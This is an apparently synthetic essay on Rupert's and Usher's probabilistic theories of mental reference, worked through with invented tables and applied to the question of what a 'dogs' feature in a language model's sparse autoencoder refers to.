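# Rupert's and Usher's probabilistic theories of extension and the labelling of network features

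## The question both theories answer, and the terms needed to follow it

In the philosophy of mind, a theory of extension tries to explain what makes a mental representation refer to the things it does. A mental representation is an inner state or symbol, such as whatever occurs in a person's head when she thinks of a horse. Its extension is the set of things it refers to, which in this case is every horse, including those she will never meet. Philosophers who work on this question want an answer in terms of causes and frequencies. They cannot say that a thought is about horses because the thinker means horses, since meaning is what they are trying to explain.

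Two theories compare probabilities to determine what a representation refers to. In Robert Rupert's *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), it refers to the natural kind (a kind that the sciences recognise, such as horses or water) that causes it most efficiently. In Marius Usher's theory (2001), it refers to the class of things with which it shares the most information, in a sense he takes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Rupert and Usher both wrote about minds and brains, but the same question now arises for artificial neural networks. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, find internal units that become active on some inputs and give them short labels such as "dogs". Whether such a unit refers to dogs, or to anything beyond the words that trigger it, is a question about extension.

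### Error and the disjunction problem

Suppose someone looks across a field on a dark night, sees a cow and thinks "horse". That single occurrence of the representation is a tokening of it. The tokening is a misrepresentation, because the cow that caused it lies outside the extension of "horse". Any theory of extension has to allow for misrepresentation, because beliefs can be true or false, as Fodor (1984) stresses in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*.

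The simplest causal theory leaves no room for error. As Rupert sets it out, the extension of a representation consists of all the members of any natural kind whose members ever cause a tokening of it. If a cow causes a person in a field to think "horse", then cows belong to the extension of "horse", so the thought is true of the cow and the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to a donkey in fog or a mule behind a hedge, so "horse" refers to horses, cows, donkeys, mules and whatever else has ever prompted the thought.

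Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. The difficulty is to explain why a representation means "horse" and not "horse or cow on a dark night". Lookalikes are only some of the unwanted causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that a dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make a person think of a dog when there is no dog in the room.

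Forbidding disjunctive extensions would not help, since some representations may have them. A person who uses one concept of jade for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, is a plausible case. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober quote Fodor's demand that a causal theory allow both for symbols whose content is a disjunction and for symbols that people sometimes misapply. They would accept a few types of belief that are never false, but they reject any theory on which misrepresentation is impossible.

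### Dretske's requirement of certainty

Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) put the causal link into the language of probability. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the central definition. Write R for the representation, or for any signal, and S for the state of affairs it might be about. R carries the information that S if and only if

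P(S given R) = 1, while P(S) without R is less than 1.

Both probabilities are conditional on what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is exactly 1, so a probability of 0.99 is too low.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that a thing is F (probability 0.91) and the information that it is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, because the joint probability may be below 0.9. Second, if C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A only about 0.83 probable. C would then not carry the information about A, even though each link in the chain met the threshold. This conflicts with what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that information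 should survive perfect copying. Third, any threshold below 1 is arbitrary, and he thinks it also breaks the tie between information and knowledge, because nobody can know that a ball drawn from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls is red merely from knowing what was in the bag.

Requiring P(S given R) to be 1 rules out error, because S then holds whenever R occurs. Dretske accepts this for information, since he says false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But the requirement causes trouble if it also has to fix what a representation refers to. Suppose a person's "horse" tokenings are caused by horses 98 times in 100 and by cows on dark nights the other two times. The probability of a horse, given the tokening, is 0.98, which fails the test. The probability of a horse or a cow is 1, which passes. "Horse" would then refer to horses or cows, and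 the tokenings caused by cows would not count as mistakes, so the disjunction problem returns.

Dretske tried to solve this difficulty by appealing to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and things that are not birds, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, the structure's function is to carry this information, much as the function of blue ink on a map is to mark water. When the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has failed to perform its function, and the child has a false belief.

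It is hard to say when the learning period ends and what exactly the learner has learned by then. Fodor's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, concerns a learner who mistakes a fox for a dog just after training. Had she met the fox just before training ended, it would have triggered the same representation, so she could just as well have learned "dog or fox" as "dog". One can reply that the teacher meant her to learn "dog", but that explains what her representation means by appeal to what the teacher meant. I see no easy way for Dretske to avoid this problem, and Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, agree that the old difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period. They also doubt that nature contains many pairs of states in which one makes the other certain. Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*,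 a commentary on Dretske's book, had already called the demand for a probability of 1 a mistake, though he did not think it fatal to the general plan.

Rupert and Usher drop the demand for certainty and instead compare candidates. A candidate here is any kind, class or pattern that could be the extension. Comparison at least answers Dretske's worry about arbitrary thresholds, since the candidate with the highest value is chosen however high or low that value is.

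### Features and the distality problem

A language model is a neural network that processes text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (This sense of "token" is unrelated to the philosophers' "tokening".) Each layer of the model then computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A feature is a unit or direction in those activations that is active on some inputs and not on others. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers frequently use a sparse autoencoder to look for directions instead. This is a second network that takes the model's activations as input and learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It is called sparse because training pushes it to use only a handful of directions at a time, so that each one is inactive on most inputs. A person or another model then reads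 the passages on which a direction is active and writes a label for it.

Now take a feature with the label "dogs" in a model that has only ever received text. Dogs play some part in making it active, but a long way back. Dogs bark, bite and get lost. People write about them. The writing results in text, the text contains patterns of tokens such as "my dog", and those patterns activate the feature:

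dogs → people writing → text → token pattern → feature

The animals at the far end of the causal chain are the distal kind. The word, string or whole context in the model's input is the proximal token pattern. The distality problem is the difficulty of explaining why a representation refers to a distant cause rather than a nearer one on the same chain.

People have such chains as well. A dog produces a pattern on someone's retina, the pattern produces the belief that a dog is there, and the belief is about the dog. Roche and Sober allow that some beliefs may be about retinal states, but they think a theory goes too far if it implies that no belief is ever about the external world. They distinguish this problem from the disjunction problem by when the candidate contents occur. "Horse" and "horse or cow" are competing descriptions of what is there at one moment, whereas the dog and the retinal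 pattern are earlier and later stages of one process. A theory can therefore solve either problem without solving the other.

Dretske's condition does not solve the problem of distality, even when every link is perfectly reliable. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound carries both pieces of information. Dretske regards this as a correct result about information, but determining which of the two a representation refers to requires a further rule.

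Almost everyone agrees that an ordinary belief about a dog is about the dog, so philosophers can test a theory by whether it gives that result. There is no such agreement about what the feature refers to. "It refers to the token pattern" would be an absurd account of most human thoughts about dogs, but it may be the right account of a unit in a text-trained model.

### Forward and backward probability

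A representation and a candidate can fail to match in two ways. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, illustrates both with cats: some things that are not cats cause "cat" tokenings, and some cats fail to cause them. Two conditional probabilities measure these mismatches, and one table is enough to define both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm worker looks at 1,000 animals at dusk, 20 horses and 980 cows.

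| | Horse | Cow | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thinks "horse" | 19 | 57 | 76 |
| Does not think "horse" | 1 | 923 | 924 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The forward probability, P(R given S), is how often the representation occurs when the candidate is present. For horses it is 19 out of 20, or 0.95 (first column). The backward probability, P(S given R), is how often the candidate is present when the representation occurs. For horses it is 19 out of 76, or 0.25 (first row). For cows the forward probability is 57 out of 980, about 0.06, and the backward probability is 57 out of 76, or 0.75. A horse is far more likely than a cow to make the farm worker think "horse", but cows cause three quarters of her "horse" thoughts.

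The two measures disagree because cows are so common. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation:

P(S given R) = P(R given S) × P(S) / P(R)

For horses this is 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.076, which is 0.25 again. The backward probability depends directly on how common a candidate is, P(S), while the forward probability depends only on what happens when the candidate is there. A theorist who uses the forward probability to settle reference will say that the farm worker's "horse" refers to horses. One who uses only the backward probability will say it refers to cows, at least in this field.

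Researchers who evaluate classifiers call these two ratios recall and precision. When they are applied to a network feature, the feature takes the place of the farm worker's thought and the label takes the place of the candidate. Recall is the share of the label's instances on which the feature is active, so it is a forward probability. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on instances of the label, so it is a backward probability. A feature that behaved like the farm worker's thought would have a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.25 for the label "horse".

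### One feature and seven candidates

The rest of the argument needs an example with more rivals. This one involves a collection of 100,000 passages of text and one feature, F, in a model that reads them. F counts as active in a passage if it is active on at least one token there, which is true of 1,000 passages. All the counts are invented.

| Candidate | Passages | Passages in which F is active |
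|---|---:|---:|
| Containing "my dog" | 200 | 200 |
| About poodles | 50 | 49 |
| Containing the word "dog" | 1,000 | 950 |
| About dogs | 1,000 | 900 |
| Occasioned by actual dogs | 800 | 560 |
| About mammals | 5,000 | 900 |
| All passages | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The candidates overlap, so the rows cannot be meaningfully added together. Every passage about poodles is also about dogs, and every passage about dogs is also about mammals. The 900 active passages about dogs account for the whole mammal figure, so F is active in none of the 4,000 passages about other mammals. The passages containing the word "dog" are not the same as the passages about dogs, because a recipe for hot dogs contains the word and a page on training a terrier may never use it.

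A passage is occasioned by actual dogs if a particular dog led somebody to write it. A vet's notes on a dog qualify. So does a letter to the council about lost sleep, if a barking dog kept the writer awake, even if the letter never mentions the dog. F is inactive in 240 of the passages occasioned by dogs but in only 100 of the passages about dogs, so at least 140 of the passages occasioned by dogs are not about dogs. An encyclopedia entry or a fairy tale can also be about dogs even though no particular dog led somebody to write it.

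"About dogs" and "dogs" are therefore different candidates, but a one-word label doesn't show which is meant. "About dogs" describes passages of text, which have that property because of what their words mean and would keep it even if every dog died. "Dogs" describes the animals themselves, which are not in the text. Of the seven rows, only "occasioned by actual dogs" counts passages by their causal connection to the animals, so it is the row to use for asking whether F refers to dogs themselves.

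## Rupert's best-test theory: the kind with the highest success rate

On Rupert's theory, the farm worker's "horse" refers to horses because a horse is much more likely than a cow to produce it, even though cows produce it more often overall. Rupert calls this the best test theory because he treats the psychological mechanisms behind a representation as a test for some kind of thing. The representation refers to the kind for which they are the best test.

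### The principle and where it applies

Rupert states his theory for terms in a language of thought. On this hypothesis, people think in inner symbols, called terms, which combine much as words combine into sentences. According to Rupert's first principle, BT1, a term in a person's language of thought has the members of a natural kind as its extension if and only if members of that kind cause the term in that person more efficiently than members of any other natural kind do.

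BT1 has two conditions. The term must be atomic, so it can't be a compound of other natural kind terms, as "male tiger" is. The person must also have no intentions that help settle what the term refers to. If someone reads about okapis and decides to use a new term for "the striped relative of the giraffe", her term refers to okapis partly because of that intention.

The second condition is meant to prevent a regress. The okapi reader's intention contains representations of stripes and giraffes, which already refer to something. If every term got its reference from an intention, there would always be more terms left to explain. Rupert makes the same complaint about theories on which "bird" refers to whatever fits a stored list of features, such as flying, singing and living in trees. Such a theory can't explain what the items on the list refer to unless another theory explains the reference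 of the most basic representations. BT1 is meant to explain these, so it mentions only causes and counts.

BT1 applies only to a narrow range of terms. Rupert concedes that it probably does not apply to an adult's "horse", although that is his main example. His best candidate is the infant's term "object", the symbol that controls how a baby recognises and handles solid things. He counts being an object as a natural property, and he treats natural properties as natural kinds. BT1 may stop applying even to this term if the child later studies physics and forms detailed intentions about what "object" should cover. Rupert expects further principles to deal with the many terms that depend on intentions, but his paper gives only the first.

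Rupert's theory may apply more easily to a network feature than to an adult's "horse". We have no obvious reason to think that a language model has intentions about what its own features should refer to, so the condition that excludes most adult terms may not exclude features.

### Calculating a success rate

The efficiency in BT1 is a ratio, which Rupert calls the success rate. It depends on four things: a kind, a person, a term in that person's language of thought, and a time. For a kind S and a term R, in one person up to one time, it is

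success rate = (occasions on which members of S have caused R) / (occasions on which members of S have caused any term at all)

If horses have made someone think something on 100 occasions, and "horse" was among her thoughts on 45 of them, the success rate of horses for "horse" is 0.45. This rate can change over time because the counts build up over her life. Horses have a low success rate for "horse" in a toddler who mistakes every horse for a dog, but the rate may be much higher by the time she is ten.

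If no platypus has ever caused a person to think anything, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Rupert stipulates that the success rate in that case is 0.

He also needs a rule for occasions when one animal causes several terms at once, as when a single look at a horse produces "horse", "brown" and "large". Such an occasion adds one to the denominator, however many terms it produces, and one to the numerator for each term that occurs. The thought "brown" therefore does not lower the success rate of horses for "horse". A herd that causes a thought counts as one cause, though Rupert admits that this may waste some evidence. The rates of different kinds for one term need not add up to 1, and several kinds can score above 0.5 for the same term.

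The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example with three kinds and a term it calls "X1".

| Kind | Occasions on which it causes any term | Occasions on which it causes "X1" | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| K1 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| K2 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| K3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

K1 is the most common cause of "X1", but K2 is the most efficient, so the encyclopedia concludes that "X1" refers to K2. The example has too few occasions to establish with confidence which kind is more efficient. Rupert wants the winner to be significantly ahead, and he suggests using the ordinary standards of statistical significance to decide what that means. K1 and K2 cause terms on nine occasions between them, and seven of those include "X1". If chance alone decided which seven, K2 would still have a perfect success rate about 42% of the time.

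Rupert's own example contrasts common and efficient causes more sharply. Perhaps only 5% of his "horse" tokenings come from horses. The rest come from chains of reasoning or from other people mentioning horses. Yet he puts the success rate of horses for "horse" at over 99%, because nearly every time a horse makes him think anything, one of his thoughts is "horse". The 5% is a backward probability, which BT1 does not use.

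The 99% success rate also differs from a forward probability, because it covers only the occasions when a horse causes some term. A horse that goes unnoticed lowers the forward probability but doesn't affect the success rate. Suppose 1,000 horses pass a man. He notices ten of them, and nine of those make him think "horse". The forward probability is 0.009, and the success rate is 0.9. Rupert points out this difference in a footnote. It matters for any comparison with recall, which counts every instance of the label whether or not anything in the network responded to it.

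The success rate also counts only encounters that have actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a well-placed electrode might produce "dog" every time, but this doesn't affect the count for someone who never has an electrode in her brain. Rupert leaves open whether merely possible encounters should sometimes count too.

### What counts as a cause

Making these counts requires knowing when a member of a kind has caused a term, which Rupert decides with a counterfactual test. A horse caused someone to think "horse" on a given occasion if and only if she would not have thought "horse" then without that horse's causal effects on her.

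The test counts very remote causes, including the thinker's own heart, because she would have had no thoughts if it had stopped affecting her brain. Rupert answers that the heart contributes equally to all her thoughts, so they all count in the denominator of its success rate. Its rate for "object" is therefore the tiny share of her thoughts that include "object". Objects themselves have a far higher rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same answer would work for LSD, provided that the drug triggers different terms on different occasions.

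The term "heart" poses a difficulty. If a person has had a million occasions of thought and "heart" figured in 200 of them, the success rate of hearts for "heart" is only 0.0002. Rupert replies that the winning kind doesn't need a high success rate, only one significantly higher than any other kind's.

Hearts probably would not have the highest score. Lungs also keep the person alive, so they contributed to the same million occasions and also score exactly 0.0002. That is just the proportion of all her thoughts that are "heart" thoughts, and any kind that makes her think "heart" at a higher rate will score higher. If garlic has made her think something on 50 occasions, and on one of them she recalled that it is supposedly good for the heart, garlic scores 0.02, a hundred times as much. Seeing real hearts at the butcher's would not help, because her own heart contributed to every thought she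 ever had, so the denominator already includes them all.

Rupert can avoid this problem because he thinks nearly everyone with a term for hearts has intentions that help fix its reference. He offers the calculation only to show that BT1 could handle such a term without those intentions. The garlic example suggests that BT1 could do so only in unusual circumstances. More generally, anything present on every occasion can score no higher than the term's overall frequency.

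### The restriction to natural kinds

Comparing success rates is enough to rule out many unwanted causes. Cows on dark nights sometimes cause "horse", but cows usually cause "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is too low for "horse" to mean cow. This does not yet rule out every disjunction that includes some cows.

If every animal the farm worker looks at makes her think something, horses have a success rate of 19 out of 20, or 0.95. Horses and cows together have a much lower rate, 76 out of 1,000, or 0.076. But a class containing the horses and only the 57 cows that looked to her like horses has a rate of nearly 0.99, because 76 of its 77 members caused "horse". If this class were a candidate, it would have the highest rate and so be the extension of "horse", and none of her mistakes about cows would count as mistakes.

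Rupert therefore admits only natural kinds as candidates. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa question whether he needs this restriction, arguing that if dogs are more efficient than foxes at causing a term, then dogs and foxes together must be less efficient than dogs alone. This is correct for whole kinds, because the score of a combined class is an average of the scores of its parts, but it fails for a class that adds to the dogs only those foxes or cows that happened to fool the observer. Those animals score 1 and pull the average up, so Rupert does seem to need the restriction.

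Rupert defines natural kinds liberally, as whatever kinds are interesting and useful to successful non-intentional science. A science is non-intentional if it does not explain things by appeal to thoughts or meanings, as with physics, chemistry and biology. A kind need not figure in a strict law, so species can qualify even though many philosophers hold that a generalisation about one species can't be a law of nature. Biologists also disagree about how to define a species, but Rupert is willing to accept the species of several rival schools if each has a good scientific use. The only drawback is that there are more success rates to compare.

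His main argument for the restriction starts from the task of explaining reference in natural terms. That task is to find a causal relation, enough like reference, between items on two lists. The first list contains the types of term in a person's head, described without mentioning what they mean. The second contains the kinds that the non-intentional sciences recognise. "Horse or cow on a dark night" is not on the second list, because no such science has a use for it. A physical description is not enough to put it there. The class of all solid objects that have ever broken a car windscreen can be described physically, but neither physics nor chemistry has generalisations about that class.

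Rupert's second argument is that psychologists get more powerful explanations by assuming that natural kind terms refer to uniform kinds. He considers the objection that, if success in psychology is enough to justify this restriction, one could equally stipulate that "horse" refers to horses and "cow" to cows, and BT1 would be unnecessary. He answers that a long list of stipulations would leave out what all the assignments have in common, which BT1 is supposed to supply. The restriction is a single choice of framework, so there is no such pattern behind it to explain.

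That seems a fair answer, although he does not argue that psychology gains from the restriction. He says only that if it gains nothing, there is much less reason to care about the disjunction problem. He adds an evolutionary argument, that natural kind terms as a type may have evolved to refer to uniform kinds, but he puts little weight on it.

The weak point is how many kinds the liberal definition allows. One of Rupert's referees asked about a male chimpanzee with an atomic term that seems to refer to female chimpanzees with oestrus swelling. Rupert can get this result if he counts the overlap of several natural kinds as a natural kind when there is a biological reason to do so. He is uneasy about this because a critic could then look for an overlap of legitimate kinds that happens to have a very high success rate and gives an absurd extension.

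The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different kind of counterexample. A small child may hear the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" many times and think of a pig nearly every time. She may have seen few real pigs, and not always worked out what they were. The question would then be more likely than a pig to cause her mental term "pig", so on Rupert's theory the term would refer to the question. The counterexample works only if questions are a natural kind. The encyclopedia presumes that they are a kind in linguistics, but Rupert could deny this on the ground that being a question depends partly on meaning.

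### Tigers, mammals and stereotypical tigers

Natural kinds are also nested. Every tiger is a mammal, so anything that points at a tiger points at a mammal too. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call the problem of explaining why a term refers to an animal as a tiger and not as a mammal the qua problem. They propose that the speaker applies a description to the sample in front of her, but that description must already have a meaning, which leads back to the regress.

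Success rates determine whether "tiger" refers to tigers or to mammals without relying on a description. Suppose tigers have caused some thought in a person on 100 occasions, and caused "tiger" on 95 of them. Mammals of all kinds, including tigers, have caused thoughts in her on 10,000 occasions, and caused "tiger" only on the same 95. The success rate for "tiger" is 0.95 with tigers and 0.0095 with mammals, so the term refers to tigers. The rate for mammals is lower because it also counts the occasions when people, cats and horses caused other thoughts.

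The term "mammal" raises the opposite problem. If she thinks "mammal" whenever she thinks "tiger", tigers may score as high for "mammal" as mammals do. Rupert accepts this but says it does no harm, because when two kinds tie, both go into the extension, and the class of all tigers and mammals is simply the class of mammals. The term might still seem to have the odd content "tiger or mammal". Rupert replies that the extension comes first, and the content is then the kind to which all and only the things in the extension belong, which is mammal.

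The tie is a special case, though. A kind's success rate is the average of the rates of the kinds inside it, weighted by how often each has caused a thought (ignoring occasions when two of them act together). Unless those rates are all the same, at least one must be higher than the rate for the whole kind. If tigers often make her think "mammal" and whales hardly ever do, tigers will have a higher success rate than mammals.

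The same arithmetic applies within a species, since typical tigers will have a higher success rate for "tiger" than tigers in general. Rupert has three replies. First, typical tigers don't seem to be a natural kind, so they aren't a candidate for the extension. Second, if they are a natural kind, they and tigers as a whole will probably both have success rates near the top, and a rule for near-ties will put all tigers in the extension. Third, if neither reply works, he doubts that this is a problem, because it isn't clear which psychological explanation requires the term to cover every tiger.

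Rupert's third reply makes the theory hard to refute, because it answers a surprising result by denying that the theory needed to give the expected one. He does not always rely on this reply. In one example, he imagines a person for whom some sorts of dog have high success rates for "dog" and others have very low ones. BT1 would include only the high-scoring sorts in the term's extension. Rupert treats this extension as too narrow and corrects it by bringing back intentions. The person intends "dog" to refer to a kind that includes all her samples, and among the kinds that do, dogs have the highest score. This repair is sensible for people, but it is not available for a representation whose owner has no such intentions.

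### Terms that refer to more than one kind

The rule for near-ties has a purpose of its own, because some terms, such as "jade", do seem to refer to two kinds. A person who can't tell jadeite from nephrite applies the term equally to both. Rupert therefore allows a term to have a truly disjunctive extension when

- two or more natural kinds have equal or roughly equal success rates for it;
- no other natural kind has a substantially higher rate;
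- there is a substantial gap between these leading kinds and those further down.

Artiga and Sebastián's example from colour vision is a good test of this clause. The human eye has three types of cone cell, and each type responds to the total energy across a broad band of wavelengths. Different mixtures of wavelengths can therefore produce the same response in all three. Surfaces that reflect light differently but look alike for this reason are metamers. Let R be a state of the visual cortex that two metamers, C1 and C2, both produce. Intuitively, R refers to C1 or C2.

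Under Rupert's clause, if C1 produces R with a success rate of 0.81 and C2 with a rate of 0.80, while no other colour scores above 0.3, both belong to R's extension. If only the colour with the highest rate counted, R would refer to C1 alone, and the person would be making a mistake each time C2 produced R, even if C2 were one of the most common colours around her.

Artiga and Sebastián do not think this solves the general problem. They point out that a representation may be ambiguous even when its two referents trigger it at quite different rates. Metamers can behave like this, since two fabrics that match under a shop's lamps may look different in daylight. If C2 is usually seen in daylight and C1 under lamps, their success rates for R will differ, and the clause will exclude one of them.

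The opposite case is worse for Rupert. Two kinds may trigger a representation equally often because the animal regularly mistakes one for the other, as a predator may take harmless droneflies for bees. The clause would then make the representation refer to both kinds, and the animal would never be wrong about either. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that success rates cannot distinguish an ambiguous representation from a regular mistake. This is hard to dispute, because the same counts could describe a person who uses one term for two minerals or a predator that is wrong half the time.

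They suggest that a theory needs some further notion, such as what the representation is for. Rupert could reply that a perceiver who treats two kinds alike in every way cannot be said to be thinking of only one of them. That is plausible for jade, at least before chemists could tell the minerals apart, but less plausible for a predator that avoids droneflies only because bees sting.

### Costs, payoffs and two kinds of reliability

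Peter Godfrey-Smith raises a more basic difficulty for any theory that always favours one direction of probability or a fixed mixture of the two. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), he mainly attacks Dretske's later theory, which combines correlation with biological function, and most of his criticism concerns theories that rely on the backward direction. He does not explicitly discuss theories that rely on the forward direction alone, but Rupert accepts that the argument would presumably apply to them, including BT1.

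Rupert starts from a distinction made by Hartry Field. A representation has high head-to-world reliability if its occurrence makes it likely that a given thing is present. It has high world-to-head reliability if the presence of the thing makes it likely that the representation occurs. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, writes these as conditional probabilities. Head-to-world reliability is the backward probability, P(S given R), and world-to-head reliability is the forward probability, P(R given S).

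Godfrey-Smith argues that animals usually have to trade one against the other, and that the best balance depends on how harmful the mistakes are. In an invented example, an animal meets 100 berries, 10 edible and 90 poisonous, and eats a berry whenever its "food" signal occurs. Each edible berry provides 5 units of energy. The example compares an eager signal with a cautious one.

| | Eager signal | Cautious signal |
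|---|---:|---:|
| Edible berries that trigger it | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Poisonous berries that trigger it | 30 of 90 | 1 of 90 |
| Forward probability for edible berries | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Backward probability for edible berries | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Net gain if each mistake costs 0.1 | 47 | 24.9 |
| Net gain if each mistake costs 3 | −40 | 22 |

The eager signal is nearly twice as good as the cautious one when the poison is mild, but when the poison is strong it does great harm, while the cautious signal is still worth having. Nanay adds that both kinds of reliability matter a great deal where food is scarce and poison is common. If a representation's usefulness can depend on either kind of reliability, it seems arbitrary to let only one determine what it refers to. According to Rupert, Godfrey-Smith proposes instead that a representation refers to a kind when the animal produces it in response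 to that kind with the balance of reliabilities that is optimal given its history.

The case that comes closest to refuting BT1 concerns mating. Suppose that becoming pregnant by a male of another species seriously harms a female. She needs to be nearly certain that the male in front of her is a member of her own species (a conspecific), but such males are plentiful, so missing nine out of ten does her little harm. Her representation "male conspecific" then has high head-to-world reliability and low world-to-head reliability.

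Rupert first suggests that "male conspecific" may be a compound of "male" and "my species", which would put it outside BT1. Even if the term is atomic, a low success rate is not a problem for BT1, because conspecific males might score only 0.1 and still score higher than any other kind. Their score could also be far higher than 0.1, since Rupert's rule excludes the males she fails to notice, and only those she takes for something else lower the score. If nine males in ten go by without causing any term and the tenth always causes "male conspecific", the success rate is 1.

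Rupert then considers a version of the example that is harder for his theory, in which males of a third species trigger the female's representation more efficiently than males of her own species do. Mating with them produces no young but does her almost no harm. BT1 now gives the wrong answer if her representation refers to males of her own species. Rupert replies that it isn't clear what the right answer is, and that Godfrey-Smith needs to argue for preferring males of her own species as the referent.

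Artiga and Sebastián argue that unless the representation refers to conspecific males, it is hard to explain the female's behaviour, or why she has such a representation at all. This is awkward for Rupert, because he holds that a theory of extension should serve successful explanations. He could reply that he meant explanations in human psychology, and that the history of a mating system belongs to evolutionary biology. That would protect BT1 as a theory of human terms, but it would mean giving up on a case in which the reference seems fairly clear.

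He does defend a limit of this kind. Godfrey-Smith's calculations assume that a representation leads automatically to one behaviour, such as an attack, since otherwise it would lead to no definite gain or loss. A human who thinks "horse" may ride the horse, paint it, or do nothing. People seldom know everything they stand to gain or lose by an action, and they don't always act rationally when they do. Rupert concludes that what would be optimal is a poor guide to what human terms refer to.

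But BT1 is supposed to cover the most primitive human terms, and these may be closer to an animal's reflexes than to adult thought. Rupert anticipates this objection and answers that the states which control human reflexes are probably sensory states that do not refer to natural kinds, so that even an infant's "object" is at least one step removed from them. If that is wrong, he hopes that its support for the principles covering more complex terms will justify BT1. He had not yet worked out those principles, so this part of his defence depends on future work.

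### Success rates for the dog feature

To apply BT1 to the feature F, we have to treat the model as the subject and its features as the subject's terms. If we also assume that every passage in the collection activates at least one feature, then all of a candidate's passages count in the denominator of its success rate, which is the fraction of those passages in which F is active.

| Candidate | Active / total | Success rate for F |
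|---|---:|---:|
| Containing "my dog" | 200 / 200 | 1.00 |
| About poodles | 49 / 50 | 0.98 |
| Containing the word "dog" | 950 / 1,000 | 0.95 |
| About dogs | 900 / 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Occasioned by actual dogs | 560 / 800 | 0.70 |
| About mammals | 900 / 5,000 | 0.18 |
| All passages | 1,000 / 100,000 | 0.01 |

The figure for actual dogs assumes that all 560 active passages pass the causal test, meaning that F would have been inactive if the particular dog had never affected the writer. A passage containing "the dog next door" passes if a barking dog led someone to write it. A passage about hot dogs probably also passes if a dog led someone to write it, since the test requires only that F would have been inactive without the dog.

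As in the tiger example, a class can score lower than a narrower class within it. Passages about mammals score only 0.18 because the 4,000 about mammals other than dogs never activate F. Passages about poodles score higher than passages about dogs in general, just as stereotypical tigers scored higher than tigers in general. The class of all passages is like the heart in that it is present on every occasion, so its score of 0.01 is just the overall frequency of F.

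These are the scores before any restriction to natural kinds, and it is far from clear that a string such as "my dog" is one. The scores equal the forward probabilities, and therefore the recall of the corresponding labels, only because every passage activates at least one term. That is a safe assumption if every feature counts as a term, since a passage of ordinary length contains many tokens, most of which will activate a few features.

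It is less safe if only some features are terms. Rupert's general view is that an inner state has an extension when good psychological explanations need it to have one, and a feature that responds only to commas may not meet that standard. Suppose 100 of the 240 inactive passages occasioned by dogs activate only features of this sort. The success rate of actual dogs would then rise from 0.70 to 0.80 (560 out of 700), while the recall for that candidate would stay at 0.70.

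## Usher's statistical theory: two comparisons of conditional probability

Rupert compares kinds to find the one that produces a given representation most efficiently. Usher makes nearly the same comparison and adds a second, which compares representations to find the one that stands for a given kind. Usher derives both comparisons from mutual information.

Usher proposed the theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) as an account of primitive concepts. It holds that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, and that mutual information determines which class that is. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004), Usher says that causation is necessary for representation but not sufficient. A thing that could never cause a representation is not in its extension, however well the two correlate. The theory uses statistics to select the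 extension from among the things that could cause the representation.

### From mutual information to the two conditions

The mutual information between a representation R and a candidate S is

log₂ [ P(R and S) / (P(R) × P(S)) ]

The denominator is how often R and S would occur together if they were independent. If they do occur together that often, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. This logarithm is the pointwise version of mutual information, for one representation and one candidate, whereas Shannon's measure averages over the presence and absence of both.

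P(R and S) is equal to P(R given S) × P(S), and also to P(S given R) × P(R). The ratio therefore has two equivalent forms:

P(R given S) / P(R) = P(S given R) / P(S)

For the farm worker's "horse" thoughts and horses, the first form is 0.95 / 0.076 and the second is 0.25 / 0.02. Both equal 12.5, or about 3.6 bits of mutual information. The second form is easier to interpret because it shows that when she thinks "horse", the probability that a horse is there rises from 0.02 to 0.25. The probability of a cow falls from 0.98 to 0.75, so her "horse" thoughts have negative mutual information with cows (about −0.4 bits), even though cows cause most of them.

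Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, show how Usher's conditions follow. To find what R refers to, we compare its mutual information with each candidate, using the form that divides by P(R). R is the same throughout, so every ratio has the same denominator, and dropping it leaves the order unchanged. We can drop the logarithm too, because a larger ratio always has a larger logarithm. Only P(R given S) is left to compare. To find which representation stands for S, we use the form that divides by P(S), which cancels in the same way. On their reading, R represents S if and only if both of these hold:

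- **Forward condition:** P(R given S) is higher than P(R given any other candidate).
- **Backward condition:** P(S given R) is higher than P(S given any other representation).

Suppose the farm worker thinks "cow" whenever she doesn't think "horse". "Horse" meets the forward condition for horses, since a horse produces it with probability 0.95 and a cow with probability 0.06. It also meets the backward condition, since the probability of a horse is 0.25 when she thinks "horse" and about 0.001 (1 in 924) when she thinks "cow". By the same table, the extension of "cow" is cows.

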